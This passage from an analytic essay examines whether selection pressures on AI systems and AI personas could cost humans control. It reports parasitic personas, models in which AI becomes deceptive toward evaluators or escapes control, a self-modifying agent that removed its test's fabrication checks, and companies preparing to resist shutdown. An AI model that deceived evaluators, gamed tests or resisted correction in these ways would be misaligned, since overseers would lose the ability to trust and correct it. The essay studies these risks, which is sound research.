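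It is also unclear how much harm the personas did. Lopez thinks that psychosis was the exception but that most personas were parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs. This is one reader's judgement of strangers' posts. Lopez also says the effects varied enormously, with some personas apparently preventing a suicide and others causing one.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. These logs are much better evidence of what happens to one person than public posts are. But many of the 19 people came from a support group and others from news stories, so this sample is also self-selected and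 can't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users could explain a good deal of what Lopez saw, without any idea that spreads from person to person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which this tendency is enough to lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. In the model, telling users about the tendency makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. Powerful people surrounded by yes-men may lose touch with reality in much the same way. However, this tendency doesn't explain why users posted seeds for strangers to try.

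Whether selection was at work depends mainly on whether the personas resembled one another because people copied them or because they came from the same model. Lopez thinks the main themes mostly arose independently, and notes that some users were upset to find strangers posting what they had thought were their own private insights. This suggests that the similarities came from the shared model. The seeds look more like copying, but to show selection one would need to know how many new personas each seed produced, and public posts don't record that.

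The way the wave ended supports the same conclusion. According to *Persona self replication experiment* (2026), a post by an AI identity researcher, OpenAI first trained its models not to support awakened personas, then sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite protests. The seeds are still online, but pasting an old conversation into another model doesn't reliably bring back the same character.

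The post adds that this worked only because OpenAI controlled the model and was willing to act, and because other companies didn't host the personas. No company can shut off a model that anyone can download. The researchers also found in a laboratory test that such a persona could be moved fairly faithfully to other models by retraining them, with help from a more capable AI. One company could still correct the harm from spiral personas, but similar harm might be harder to correct next time.

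### A persona with aims, or a pattern of text

Lopez and others disagree about what was spreading. Lopez thinks the persona is the agent and the AI model is only what it runs on. A persona often kept its character when a user moved it to another company's model, and often the persona had suggested the move. Lopez considers several explanations, including that AI was deliberately preparing for a takeover, but thinks the parasitic behaviour most likely emerged mostly without a plan, through personas that were not usually malicious.

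*Persona Parasitology* (Douglas 2026) disagrees about the persona. It argues that what spreads is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. (Raymond Douglas was also a main author of *Gradual Disempowerment*.) If so, we can learn little about the danger from the persona's intentions. For example, an aunt who forwards a chain letter promising good luck may sincerely wish you well, and her sincerity may be why you pass it on.

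This bears on whether humans can lose control without AI agents being involved. If personas have aims and choose their words to get copied, spiral personas are an early and rather clumsy case of AI agents seeking influence. If the pattern spreads regardless of the persona's aims, they are closer to selection without an agent. The public posts fit either account. A persona that asks its user to post a manifesto looks as if it has a plan, but the parasitic fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass looks that way too, and it has no plan.

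Douglas's account has the advantage of making predictions. In biology, a parasite that needs its host to stay active tends to do less harm than one that can spread without it. Douglas applies this to the ways in which a pattern of text might travel:

- A persona that depends on a long private relationship should be fairly mild, because a user who ends up in hospital stops talking to it.
- One that spreads through public posts can do more harm, since the user only has to function long enough to post. A dramatic breakdown might even attract attention.
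- One that spreads through training data can do more harm still, because it no longer needs the user after the manifesto is online.
- If a pattern passes directly between AI systems, selection does nothing to protect people at all.

This is the host-dependence argument applied to single users instead of whole communities. Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to one route, and that if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, this would count against strong selection. He also expected new disguises to appear if companies tried to suppress the personas. Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT took away the personas' main host before much of this could happen, so the predictions have barely been tested. In real activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread self-copying ideas but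 no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

Some readers of Douglas's post doubted that selection was needed to explain the personas. One argued that training had rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual talk because some users loved it. The reader added that new cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone, whereas a contagious idea should have spread to other models. Training is probably the best explanation of where the personas came from, but training of this kind is itself a form of selection, in which human approval determines which habits a model keeps.

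Another reader objected that a model able to reason about its audience doesn't have to rely on blind selection. Unlike a virus, a chatbot can consider what you would like to hear and write that. Douglas accepts that this could make adaptation faster and more deliberate, but doubts that reasoning will account for most of the adaptation. People learned to soak bitter cassava to make it safe long before anyone knew about the poison in it, and Douglas thinks much of human progress came from keeping what worked in this way. Similarly, the many variations that users and models try may turn up things no single model would have thought of. Douglas admits to being unsure about this. If the objection is right, more of the danger would come from agents as models improve, because the models would be making the important choices.

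Another objection is that the users were willing. An early commenter on Lopez's post suggested that they may have thought they were helping conscious beings in distress, which would be misguided but kind. The commenter argued that calling this parasitism is like describing Christianity as a strange text that makes its hosts build large halls, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Lopez replied that consent doesn't affect whether something is a parasite, since an ant infected by a fungus might feel wonderful and want to share the feeling, and the fungus would still be a parasite.

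Lopez is right that willingness doesn't rule out selection, but the commenter is right that predicting what will spread requires knowing what people believe and why it moves them. Willingness also matters for whether anyone has lost control. A user who would stop posting on learning that the persona wasn't conscious is acting on a mistake that other people can correct. It is more worrying if the user would keep posting anyway.

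### Copied or rebuilt

All of this assumes that ideas spread by copying, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber and later researchers such as Nicolas Claidière and Thom Scott-Phillips think is mostly wrong. Under their cultural attraction theory, people rarely copy an idea. They take in part of it and rebuild the rest from what they already know and find natural. Jansson contrasts this theory, which explains cultural change by biased transformation, with Boyd and Richerson's appeal to selection.

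Suppose a child draws a cat with a slightly odd face, and twenty classmates copy the drawing in turn, each seeing only the one before. The last drawing will probably look like an ordinary cat, because each child shifts the drawing a little towards the cat that children tend to draw. This can happen even if nobody prefers the ordinary cats or copies them more often. The theory's term for the form that the copies drift towards is an "attractor".

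If most culture works like this, part of the argument fails. Harmful ideas couldn't get steadily better at spreading, because each retelling would undo the last improvement, and the ten-round calculation would apply to very few cases. Culture would also stay close to what human minds find easy and appealing, which is reassuring as long as human minds do the rebuilding.

AI models reconstruct ideas when they retell them. In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas along a chain of agents, each of which met only its neighbours and lost its memory of the conversation afterwards. Many of the ideas changed along the way, and the urge to pass something on often survived much better than the content. A message about the importance of American technology became one about the kind of computer the agents were running on. Another message, about AI rights, stopped mentioning rights and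 described only the chain of minds passing it on.

Messages on quite different subjects also came to include similar language about consciousness, persistence and resonance. These themes resemble those of the spiral personas, although the researchers used several newer models. This looks very much like an attractor, and it belongs to the models, no matter how much of it they learned from human writing.

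So a different form of the argument still holds. AI could pull culture away from people even if no variant outcompetes another, because models rebuild whatever passes through them in their own way. For example, millions of people might ask a few models to tidy up their letters, sermons and school essays. If the models slightly favour certain phrases and opinions, all that writing will shift in the same direction, even if nobody copies anybody else.

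Some of the original argument also still holds. Godfrey-Smith showed that selection doesn't need exact copies, and computers can make exact copies whenever someone wants them. Jansson suggests that the disagreement may partly be about the level of detail, since a story can keep its plot while every sentence changes. The point about group survival holds whether people copy their customs or rebuild them, because a community that has died out can do neither.

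The two versions differ in what people could do about the problem. If seeds were the main cause of the spiral personas, someone would have to keep hunting for them and their successors. If the main cause was the way one model rebuilt whatever users gave it, retraining or replacing that model would fix most of the trouble, and this is roughly what happened. But a company can correct such a tendency only if it notices it, and only in models it still controls.

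## The view that selection is dangerous because it breeds selfish AI agents

People copy AI models, just as they copy firms and ideas. Developers keep the models that do well, drop the others and build new ones from those they kept. Hendrycks fears that this process will favour deceptive, power-seeking models, whatever their developers intend.

### From competition to selfishness

The argument has four steps:

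1. AI development meets the conditions for selection.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces largely decides which systems do well, and it can wear down the safety measures of any single developer.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Cooperation evolves too, but only under conditions that Hendrycks doesn't expect to hold between advanced AI and people.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish, in the sense that they have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

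Suppose two companies each tell an AI agent to plan a marketing campaign. One adds the rule "don't break the law", and the other adds "don't get caught breaking the law". The two agents behave alike nearly all the time, but the second does better in the occasional case where a crime would be profitable and nobody would notice. Its company grows, and other companies copy the agent.

In Hendrycks's story, people check such agents carefully at first but stop after months or years of not having to correct them. They give the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. An agent stays in service longer if it can persuade its overseers not to have an off switch, or if it has become essential to a power grid. Eventually AI systems design their own successors. An AI generation might then last only minutes, so millions could pass in a human lifetime.

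Hendrycks also tells an optimistic story in which one laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI, its researchers are all trustworthy, and it sells the product cheaply enough to discourage others from building their own. This story is safe largely because the laboratory has no rivals. If it had rivals, its care wouldn't be enough, because somebody else's less scrupulous AI would outcompete its products.

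In this account, agents that seek power do the damage, but nobody asked for them to seek it. Customers only wanted good marketing campaigns, and selection made the agents seek power. Hendrycks therefore takes a position between those who think selection alone is enough for humans to lose control and those who think humans can lose control only to misaligned agents. He thinks the agents are necessary, and that selection produces them.

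The third step is the most doubtful. Animals help their relatives, who share their genes, and they help others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that AI systems far more capable than people would help us for either reason, since they aren't our relatives and we might have little to offer them.

### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*) that AI development meets the conditions for selection. They object that these conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet all of them and still have little in common with evolution in the wild.

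Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith's later work, which treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring differ from their parents by small random changes and inherit traits only from those parents. AI development fits this description poorly. Engineers make large changes on purpose and can partly predict their effects. Companies also borrow methods from their rivals, so an AI system can inherit traits from systems other than its direct predecessors. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less influence as a result.

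The point about tangled descent seems weak. Bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated neighbours, which makes resistance spread faster. A profitable but harmful trick should also spread faster if companies can copy it from one another, even if no single line of models wins.

A better objection, and the most important one according to Boudry and Friederich, is that breeders can use foresight to choose which traits to select. Farmers have put cattle through intense selection for thousands of years, but the cattle became docile because farmers wanted docile animals and rarely bred from bulls that gored people. The genes for docility can still be called "selfish" in the biologist's technical sense, since they left more copies than their rivals did. But they did so by making the animal easier to live with, so calling the genes selfish doesn't imply that the animal itself is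 selfish.

Boudry and Friederich argue that fierce market competition needn't work like blind selection either, because companies choose AI systems for particular uses and may well prefer obedient, unaggressive ones. The paper compares AI with nuclear energy and aviation, which also carry serious risks.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case. If superintelligent AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection would favour whatever helped them survive and beat their competitors. Such systems would resist anyone who tried to reprogram them or switch them off. Boudry and Friederich leave aside a separate argument, that power is useful for almost any goal and AI might therefore seek it even without selection.

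### Who is the breeder?

The comparison with farming holds only if someone has the farmer's role. A farmer decides which animals breed, lives with the results and wants the whole herd to be safe. With AI, several groups share this role, and they want different things.

Domestication would protect the owners of AI agents much better than it would protect everyone else. A company that buys an agent wants it to be tame towards the company, just as people bred guard dogs to be gentle with their owners and bite strangers. The agent that breaks the law discreetly is also perfectly obedient, since its owner only told it not to get caught.

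Ordinary users also select chatbots by continuing to use the ones they enjoy, but they can't see every trait they are selecting for. Pug breeders wanted flat faces and also got dogs with breathing trouble. Similarly, users who liked GPT-4o's warmth also rewarded its habit of agreeing with them.

Rival developers know the most about their models, but they are also under the most pressure to release them quickly. A developer that finds its new model a little too likely to mislead people can either spend another month retraining it or release it before a competitor releases one.

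None of this is blind selection, so Boudry and Friederich are right that Hendrycks can't simply carry over conclusions from wild animals. However, people choosing with foresight only remove traits they can see and have some reason to mind. Both conditions hold in aviation, because a crash is public and kills the airline's own customers. But if an AI agent quietly cheats people who have never dealt with its owner, the owner is unlikely to notice and has little reason to mind.

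In 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI could bring "a new major transition in evolution", a term biologists use for changes as large as the appearance of multicellular life. Boudry restated the domestication view the same year in *Domesticated, not feral*, calling evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat". Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe the discussion as being about whether people will go on directing the evolution of AI.

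The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict disaster from AI to produce a formal model of it. Several models of evolving AI systems have now appeared, and readers can use them to check which assumptions lead to harm.

### Programs that design their successors

Genetic mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, therefore models all possible programs as a tree. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, the successors propose their own, and no line ever returns to an earlier program. People can't control what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, and this amount is the program's fitness.

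Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If the tree has only one branch and each program on it designs a slightly worse one, the whole population gets steadily worse. Harris's main theorem needs two more assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, *f*\*, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which keeps the same fitness and only ever makes more locked copies. The average fitness of the population then approaches the limit:

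⟨*f*(*t*)⟩ → *f*\* as *t* → ∞.

To see why, suppose that the best reachable program multiplies tenfold each round, and that η is 0.1. At least a tenth of the unlocked programs' offspring are then locked copies, so the unlocked programs as a group can grow at most ninefold each round. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 9.5 grow 9.5-fold, so they eventually vastly outnumber the unlocked programs. Locked copies with a fitness of 9.9 later outnumber those in the same way, and the fitness of the dominant copies keeps rising towards ten.

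Whether this is good for people depends on why they hand out the computing power. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving the people who evaluate it, and a program can have any amount of either. The sum reaches its limit only if both parts do, so the population becomes as capable and as deceptive as it can be.

This result assumes that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught most lies and removed the programs that told them, honest programs would have higher fitness, and the same theorem would predict honesty. Harris also warns that a high average isn't always enough, since a single bad program might cause a catastrophe even if nearly all the others are excellent.

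Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, because programs would then gain nothing by fooling human judges. Harris acknowledges that programs could still cheat on the tests. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect fabricated tool use.

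The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs can't adjust their designs in response to what people do. It therefore can't show whether the programs would learn to conspire or to time their deception.

### Selection by test score

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied selection by alignment tests. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it actually does. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. In every round, models with better test scores leave more copies.

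The share of beliefs that were deceptive rose from 25% to about 35% when the two numbers were unrelated, and fell to zero when they matched perfectly. The strength of selection had little effect on the final share, which stayed between 19% and 21% across a wide range of settings. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner.

In a second version, one group of beliefs was beneficial, one was harmful but looked just as good on the test, and a neutral group looked worse. When the harmful group made up 10% of beliefs at the start, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because some neutral beliefs also do harm while scoring well, and so count as deceptive. But we should expect some increase. If the other 90% were half beneficial and half neutral, removing every neutral belief would raise the harmful group's share from 10% to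 18%, even though harmful beliefs never scored better than beneficial ones.

In this simulation, harmful beliefs spread because the test doesn't distinguish them from good ones, not because it rewards harm. In a later version with mutation, Eicher got a significant drop in deception without a loss in test scores only by both improving the evaluators and changing the tests over time.

### Faster evolution towards the wrong target

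In Eicher's simplest models, agents only inherit their behaviour, but real AI systems also learn, and some search for improvements to themselves. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms. In Darwinian evolution, agents keep the behaviour they inherit. In Lamarckian evolution, they also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they first try out variants of themselves, then continue learning from the best one.

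In the main example, agents used to do best by taking a certain action 40% of the time, and now they do best at 60%. Only one agent in 10,000 already behaves that way. With selection alone, the population needs about 145 generations to regain 99% of the growth it lost through the change. If learning also closes a tenth of the gap each generation, it needs about 22. If the agents also try just one variant of themselves per generation, it needs about six.

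This speed depends on the evaluator having the right target. If its target is 50% instead of 60%, the searching agents settle on 50% while their scores keep improving, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. The population can still recover if some agents with the right behaviour survive and real results determine which agents reproduce. But by Lo and Zhao's formula, the descendants of the one agent in 10,000 with the right behaviour would take roughly 450 generations to make up half of the population.

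This is awkward for the domestication reply. Agent-directed evolution is a long way from blind selection, and in this model blind selection is what finally corrects the mistake. (The "right" behaviour here is only what the environment rewards, so the correction needn't be good for people.)

The environment may also change between training and use. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. In each generation, all copies of an agent face the same conditions, and those that make the unrewarded choice leave no offspring. If every copy always finishes the task, the line dies out in the first generation that rewards following the rule. The fastest-growing line has 80% of its copies finish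 the task and 20% follow the rule.

Selection produces good conduct about as often as the environment rewards it. It favours agents that always keep a rule when people never reward breaking it, but training that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that break the rule whenever it would stop them from finishing. Agents can learn good conduct from people, but Brennan and colleagues find that later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo it, although more experience with people makes it harder to undo.

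The 80-to-20 split depends on all copies facing the same conditions and on losers leaving no offspring. Markets are rarely so harsh, and the best split could differ under milder conditions.

### When helping people pays

The novelist Samuel Butler guessed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this guess with a model in which AI systems can spend some of their resources on serving people or use them all to copy themselves.

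Even if AI systems depend on people, helping people spreads only if they direct their support towards the systems that help. Otherwise, when one line of AI systems makes people better off, they can support more AI of every kind, including lines that contributed nothing. The helpful line's competitors then share the benefit without doing any of the work.

Lo and Zhao find that such support can work as insurance. Copies of the same model share software and hardware, so one fault can bring them all down together, and people then decide which ones to restore. Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in each AI generation, *c* the share of its resources that a system gives up by helping, and *s* the accuracy with which people restore helpful systems and not the others. If restoration is the only support people give, selection favours a helpful share of

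*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

where *h* is the AI systems' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of what people can do for them. (A result below zero means that no systems help, and one above 1 means that all do.)

With a 2% chance of failure and a cost of 10%, the helpful share is 20% when accuracy is perfect and dependence is complete. It falls to about 8% when accuracy is 90%. If AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, the helpful share falls to zero even with perfect accuracy.

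Also rewarding helpful systems when nothing has gone wrong works much better. If the reward more than covers the cost of helping, selection favours systems that always help. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward worth 12.5% of a system's normal earnings would be enough. This resembles Boudry and Friederich's picture of a sensible breeder.

But people may not keep breeding AI systems sensibly. Checking what the systems do takes effort, and people who never check still benefit from well-behaved AI. In the model, people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't, until almost nobody checks. That is a strange way to model human habits, since people can change their minds within a lifetime and governments can pay inspectors. Still, the free-rider problem is real, and it makes it harder to find anyone to select AI systems the way a farmer selects livestock.

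Some helpfulness may also not be enough to protect people. Lo and Zhao assume that AI systems harm people when they aren't helping them, and that the effect grows as AI becomes more common. The human population can then die out even though selection still favours some helping. In one set of 1,000 simulations, people came out ahead within ten human generations 52% of the time. All the simulations had the same starting point, so the outcomes differed by chance. Early failures of AI systems could help people by slowing the growth of AI.

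In this model, AI systems that can't restore themselves at all can't wipe people out, because every loss of people also weakens the AI. This protection ends once machines can keep themselves running, as it does with ideologies that need AI hosts.

### What decides whether harmful traits spread

These models support only part of Hendrycks's argument. They show that harmful behaviour can spread among AI systems without anyone intending it, even if the systems aren't agents. Harris treats the programs as purely mechanical, and Lo and Zhao don't assume that AI systems think about human welfare. But no model derives a drive for power. The modellers include deception or self-interest as an option and set its payoff, so Hendrycks's third step remains a claim about what real markets reward.

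The models also differ on whether stricter selection helps. In Eicher's simulation, it mostly changes the speed of the process. In Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence, stronger penalties first encourage real compliance, but if evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties can give AI systems more to gain from faking compliance or escaping control. Lo and Zhao's model is probably the better guide to capable AI, because the AIs in Eicher's simulation can't respond to being tested.

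They agree that selection doesn't inherently favour selfish AI. Harmful traits spread when they lead to more copies than harmless ones do, or when the test used for selection doesn't distinguish between the two. Whether that happens depends on how well people can judge what an AI system does, whether the systems that behave well receive the benefits of doing so, and who controls copying. Harris's model assumes that people have this control, and Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while they keep it.

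Moderately good judgement may not be enough. With Lo and Zhao's figures of a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, people who restored the right systems 80% of the time and offered no other reward would end up with AI that never helped them.

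## The view that humans lose control only to misaligned agents

Breeding AI systems would be much easier if people could build ones that reliably do what their owners want. An AI system is aligned with someone if it tries to do what that person wants, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Some alignment researchers think that if AI were aligned, competition and culture could still do harm, but people would still be able to correct it. On this view, humans lose control only if misaligned AI systems stop them from correcting the harm.

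One argument for this view is that aligned AI would look after its owners however fierce the competition became. Another is that taking control from people who object is hard without planning ahead, which selection can't do.

### Where the owners' interest would go

Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* on 31 March 2021, and a long argument followed in the comments. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought that the Production Web, in which automated companies use up what people need to live, was an ordinary alignment failure because the companies' software isn't aligned with its owners. Critch asked which decision in the story showed this, since a bad ending alone doesn't prove that any particular system was misaligned.

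Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered by asking what an aligned company would do differently. It would also automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its earnings, because competition rewards this. But competition doesn't determine who eventually spends the money. People buy shares because they expect dividends, and an aligned chief executive would pay those dividends. Christiano couldn't find the step at which all these companies stop working for their shareholders.

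The end of the story is especially puzzling if the AI is aligned. The machines still get new factories and electricity while people run out of food and oxygen. An aligned AI would put at least as much effort into securing oxygen for people as into supplying the machines. It would also warn the board, because a catastrophe that kills the shareholders is a failure by the AI's own standards.

Christiano added that people already compete and trade, and that most of what they make is still something people want. Critch was less sure, because many people feel that their employers use them for ends that have little to do with their own values.

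Another reader pointed out that a high share price isn't always good for the shareholders. A factory might raise its profits by polluting the river its shareholders drink from. An AI that cared only about the share price would then harm the people it was supposed to serve. But these owners have asked for the wrong thing, and could ask for something better once they noticed, especially if an honest AI explained the problem.

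### The chief executive who stops checking in

Critch's main reply was that alignment is a matter of degree. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero, whereas multiplying 1 by itself always gives 1. Similarly, an AI that is very nearly aligned might end up far from what people want. This comparison assumes that small errors compound and that nobody corrects them along the way, so the outcome depends heavily on how often people check.

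Critch then described how a company might stop checking:

1. An automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions close to what the board wants.
2. The board notices that these meetings make the company slower than its competitors.
3. It tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will get worse from the board's point of view, but the board tells it to go ahead.
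4. Other boards do the same. They all wish that everyone would slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach.

Each board approves every step, and the AI follows instructions. Critch therefore sees the loss of control mainly as a failure of bargaining between companies.

Christiano replied that the chief executive in this story is plainly misaligned. If an AI takes your property and gives it back only if you check on it every day, the problem is the AI, not how often you check. An aligned chief executive could act quickly all year and still hand over the money when the shareholders asked.

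Critch and Christiano seem to disagree about what the board's meetings are for. If the meetings tell AI agents what the board wants, skipping them leads to honest mistakes, which people can usually correct. An honest gardener left alone for the summer may plant the wrong flowers, but won't sell the house. If the meetings are needed to prevent that kind of betrayal, the agents are misaligned.

Critch's story depends on the worse kind of mistake, because it ends with people unable to stop the companies. Honest mistakes could also be disastrous if they were large and permanent, but an aligned AI would presumably be more careful with irreversible decisions. Christiano's argument about this case is therefore stronger than Critch's.

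The case still shows why a board might knowingly keep a misaligned AI in charge. Critch expects companies to use a system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over their competitors, without waiting until it is safe for the whole world. One reader suggested that the disagreement also depends on how hard the checks are. If a small team can do them in a couple of days, better institutions might be enough to keep companies doing them. If a check takes a large fraction of the effort of training the AI, companies will be much more tempted to skip it, and fixing the AI itself would make more sense.

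Critch agreed with another reader that the Production Web would become much less plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination. This claim is weaker than the claim that competition alone can make humans lose control. It also makes misaligned AI part of the explanation, even if companies use it because of competition.

### Could aligned AI help people bargain?

If boards fail to agree because bargaining is hard, their AI systems might bargain for them. Kosoy suggested that even AI systems not designed to cooperate could design other systems that are. Each would have a reason to do so if it saw even a small chance that its competitors would do the same. Kosoy thought this needed more research, but that solving alignment might also solve most of the cooperation problem.

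Carl Shulman, who also joined the discussion, thought that governments would step in before companies destroyed everyone. A few powers produce a large share of the world's output, and they regulate companies and fight wars over much less than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these powers' leaders that they themselves were going to die. These governments are few enough to make a deal feasible, and rich enough to accept large costs and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war rather than to slowing climate change, where each country has much less to fear for itself. The argument would be weaker if small companies or countries could build equally powerful AI.

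Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Shulman thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk. These are personal estimates, and the two disagreed mainly about how governments would behave.

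In another of Critch's examples, the AI does exactly what its users want. Two countries care about people, but in one a group emerges that cares only about efficient business. The group grows too gradually to alarm anyone and makes its country richer. The other country starts to fall behind and lets a similar group grow. In the end, the people who care about human survival have little power left in either country.

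Christiano asked why such a group would win. People who care about human welfare can also invest for the future, and Christiano thinks looking after everyone would cost them very little. Critch suggested that the business groups might get good at making deals with each other. For example, two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Christiano doubted that industries in rival countries would cooperate better than the countries themselves, because a firm that gave away its know-how would lose money.

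This example doesn't involve misaligned AI, but other humans take control first. Critch says those humans might later lose control of their own lives, through carelessness or even by choice. This later loss matters most for whether humans as a whole can lose control, but the example includes no detailed account of how it would happen.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, prompted a similar dispute. One critic argued that people wouldn't even need to cooperate to keep control, because selfishness would be enough. Shareholders, directors and politicians all want to keep their power, so they could ask an aligned AI whether a proposed change would take it away, and refuse the change if it would.

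One reply was that powerful people already have less freedom than this suggests. A prime minister who wants to stay in office has to serve the state's interests, and a chief executive has to serve the company's. AI systems might also be loyal to institutions instead of people, in which case they might refuse to help citizens take power back from their government.

One of Kulveit's co-authors asked more generally whether problems that require cooperation get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at the same time. In an arms race, AI diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they couldn't take back. The co-author compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest and have honest human representatives. The representatives do their best, but other humans keep bidding up the price of the land, so the monkeys have to sell the forest and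 then go broke paying rent.

The monkeys lose even though their representatives are aligned with them, but they lose to humans who aren't aligned with monkeys and are better at making money. The example is a good argument that having an honest AI of your own may not be enough if many other powerful AI systems don't care about you. It is a much weaker argument that people would lose control if every AI system faithfully served a human owner.

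### Selection has no foresight

Even if some AI systems are misaligned, the process that spreads them might be easy to stop if nothing in it can plan. In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguished two kinds of optimisation, selection and control. A selection process tries many candidates, evaluates each one and keeps the best. Demski's term also covers an engineer who tests a hundred wing designs. A control process, such as a guided missile, acts in the world as it goes along. The missile gets only one flight, so it can't start again after a wrong turn.

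Taking control of a society is more like the missile's problem. If the first attempt fails and people respond by switching everything off, nothing is left that could learn from the failure. A planning AI can reduce this risk by selecting among many plans inside its own model of the world, where failures do little harm, before it acts on one. Competition between firms has no such model, so a bad idea fails only when a real firm tries it.

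This also makes it hard for selection to favor traits that bring a loss now and a gain later. Suppose some automated companies happen to build their own power stations, which would keep them running if a government cut off their electricity. No government has ever done this, so for now the power stations are a waste of money. If they make these companies shrink by 5% a year relative to their competitors, the companies' relative size falls by about 40% in ten years and by more than 90% in fifty. By the time a government tries to cut off the electricity, few of the prepared companies may be left.

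A planning AI could build a power station the year before it needed one. Critch's post includes a faster version of the Production Web in which automated companies often plan ahead like this. They give homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, run news sites that portray the companies favorably, and fortify their factories against each other in case of war. Each of these measures uses resources now and benefits the company only if it has correctly guessed what someone will do later.

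Selection can prepare for dangers that keep coming back. A young squirrel hides nuts before its first winter, although it has never seen snow, because squirrels that didn't hide nuts tended to starve in earlier winters. But selection can't prepare a company for the first shutdown in history, except by accident, because there were no earlier shutdowns to weed out unprepared companies.

### When attempts at suppression breed resistance

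People rarely get rid of something at the first attempt, and each failed attempt selects for whatever can survive it. A course of antibiotics kills most of the bacteria in a patient, but any that happen to tolerate the drug survive and multiply. If doctors keep using the same drug, it may eventually stop working, even though the bacteria don't plan to resist it.

The same could happen with software that people copy. Imagine that a social network deletes automated accounts once a month and that an ordinary one has a 10% chance of surviving. One account in a thousand happens to post at irregular hours, which raises its chance to 50%. After each sweep, the owners copy the surviving accounts until there are as many as before. The odds of finding an irregular account instead of an ordinary one then go up fivefold each month:

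odds after *n* sweeps = 5^*n* / 999.

Irregular accounts make up about 38% of the total after four sweeps and about 76% after five. The network now needs a new method, even if none of the owners worked out why some accounts survived.

This kind of resistance depends on some accounts surviving. If the first sweep had caught every account, there would have been nothing to copy. It also depends on having many different variants. Suppose one variant in a million can survive a measure that nobody has tried before. The chance that at least one survives is only about 1% among 10,000 variants, but it is almost certain among ten million. A million copies of one AI model may count as a single variant here, because whatever stops one copy will probably stop them all.

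People can make such luck less likely by using two measures at once. If one variant in a million survives each measure, and surviving one doesn't help with the other, only one in a trillion survives both. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together.

So the argument from foresight is strong when people stop something rare and uniform all at once, but weaker when they suppress something common and varied a little at a time, as governments and platforms usually do.

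### Persistence is not resistance

A harmful process can also continue through persistence, meaning that people don't want to give up its benefits. In resistance, the process has a trait that makes attempts to stop it fail, such as the irregular posting hours. One way to distinguish them is to imagine fully compensating everyone who benefits from the process for losing it. Persistence would end, because nobody would have a reason to keep the process going, but resistance would remain, as the bacteria would still survive the drug.

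In Critch's third version of the Production Web, people depend on the companies to survive. This is partly a case of persistence, because closing the companies would leave people without food whether or not the companies had planned that dependence.

A change can become practically irreversible just by lasting long enough. Suppose a city lets its waterworks decay because an automated company supplies water more cheaply. The city could switch back in a week during the first year, but after twenty years it would have to lay new pipes and train engineers while a million people waited for water. Effects can also outlast their cause. After users of X stopped using its algorithmic feed, they kept following accounts it had introduced them to.

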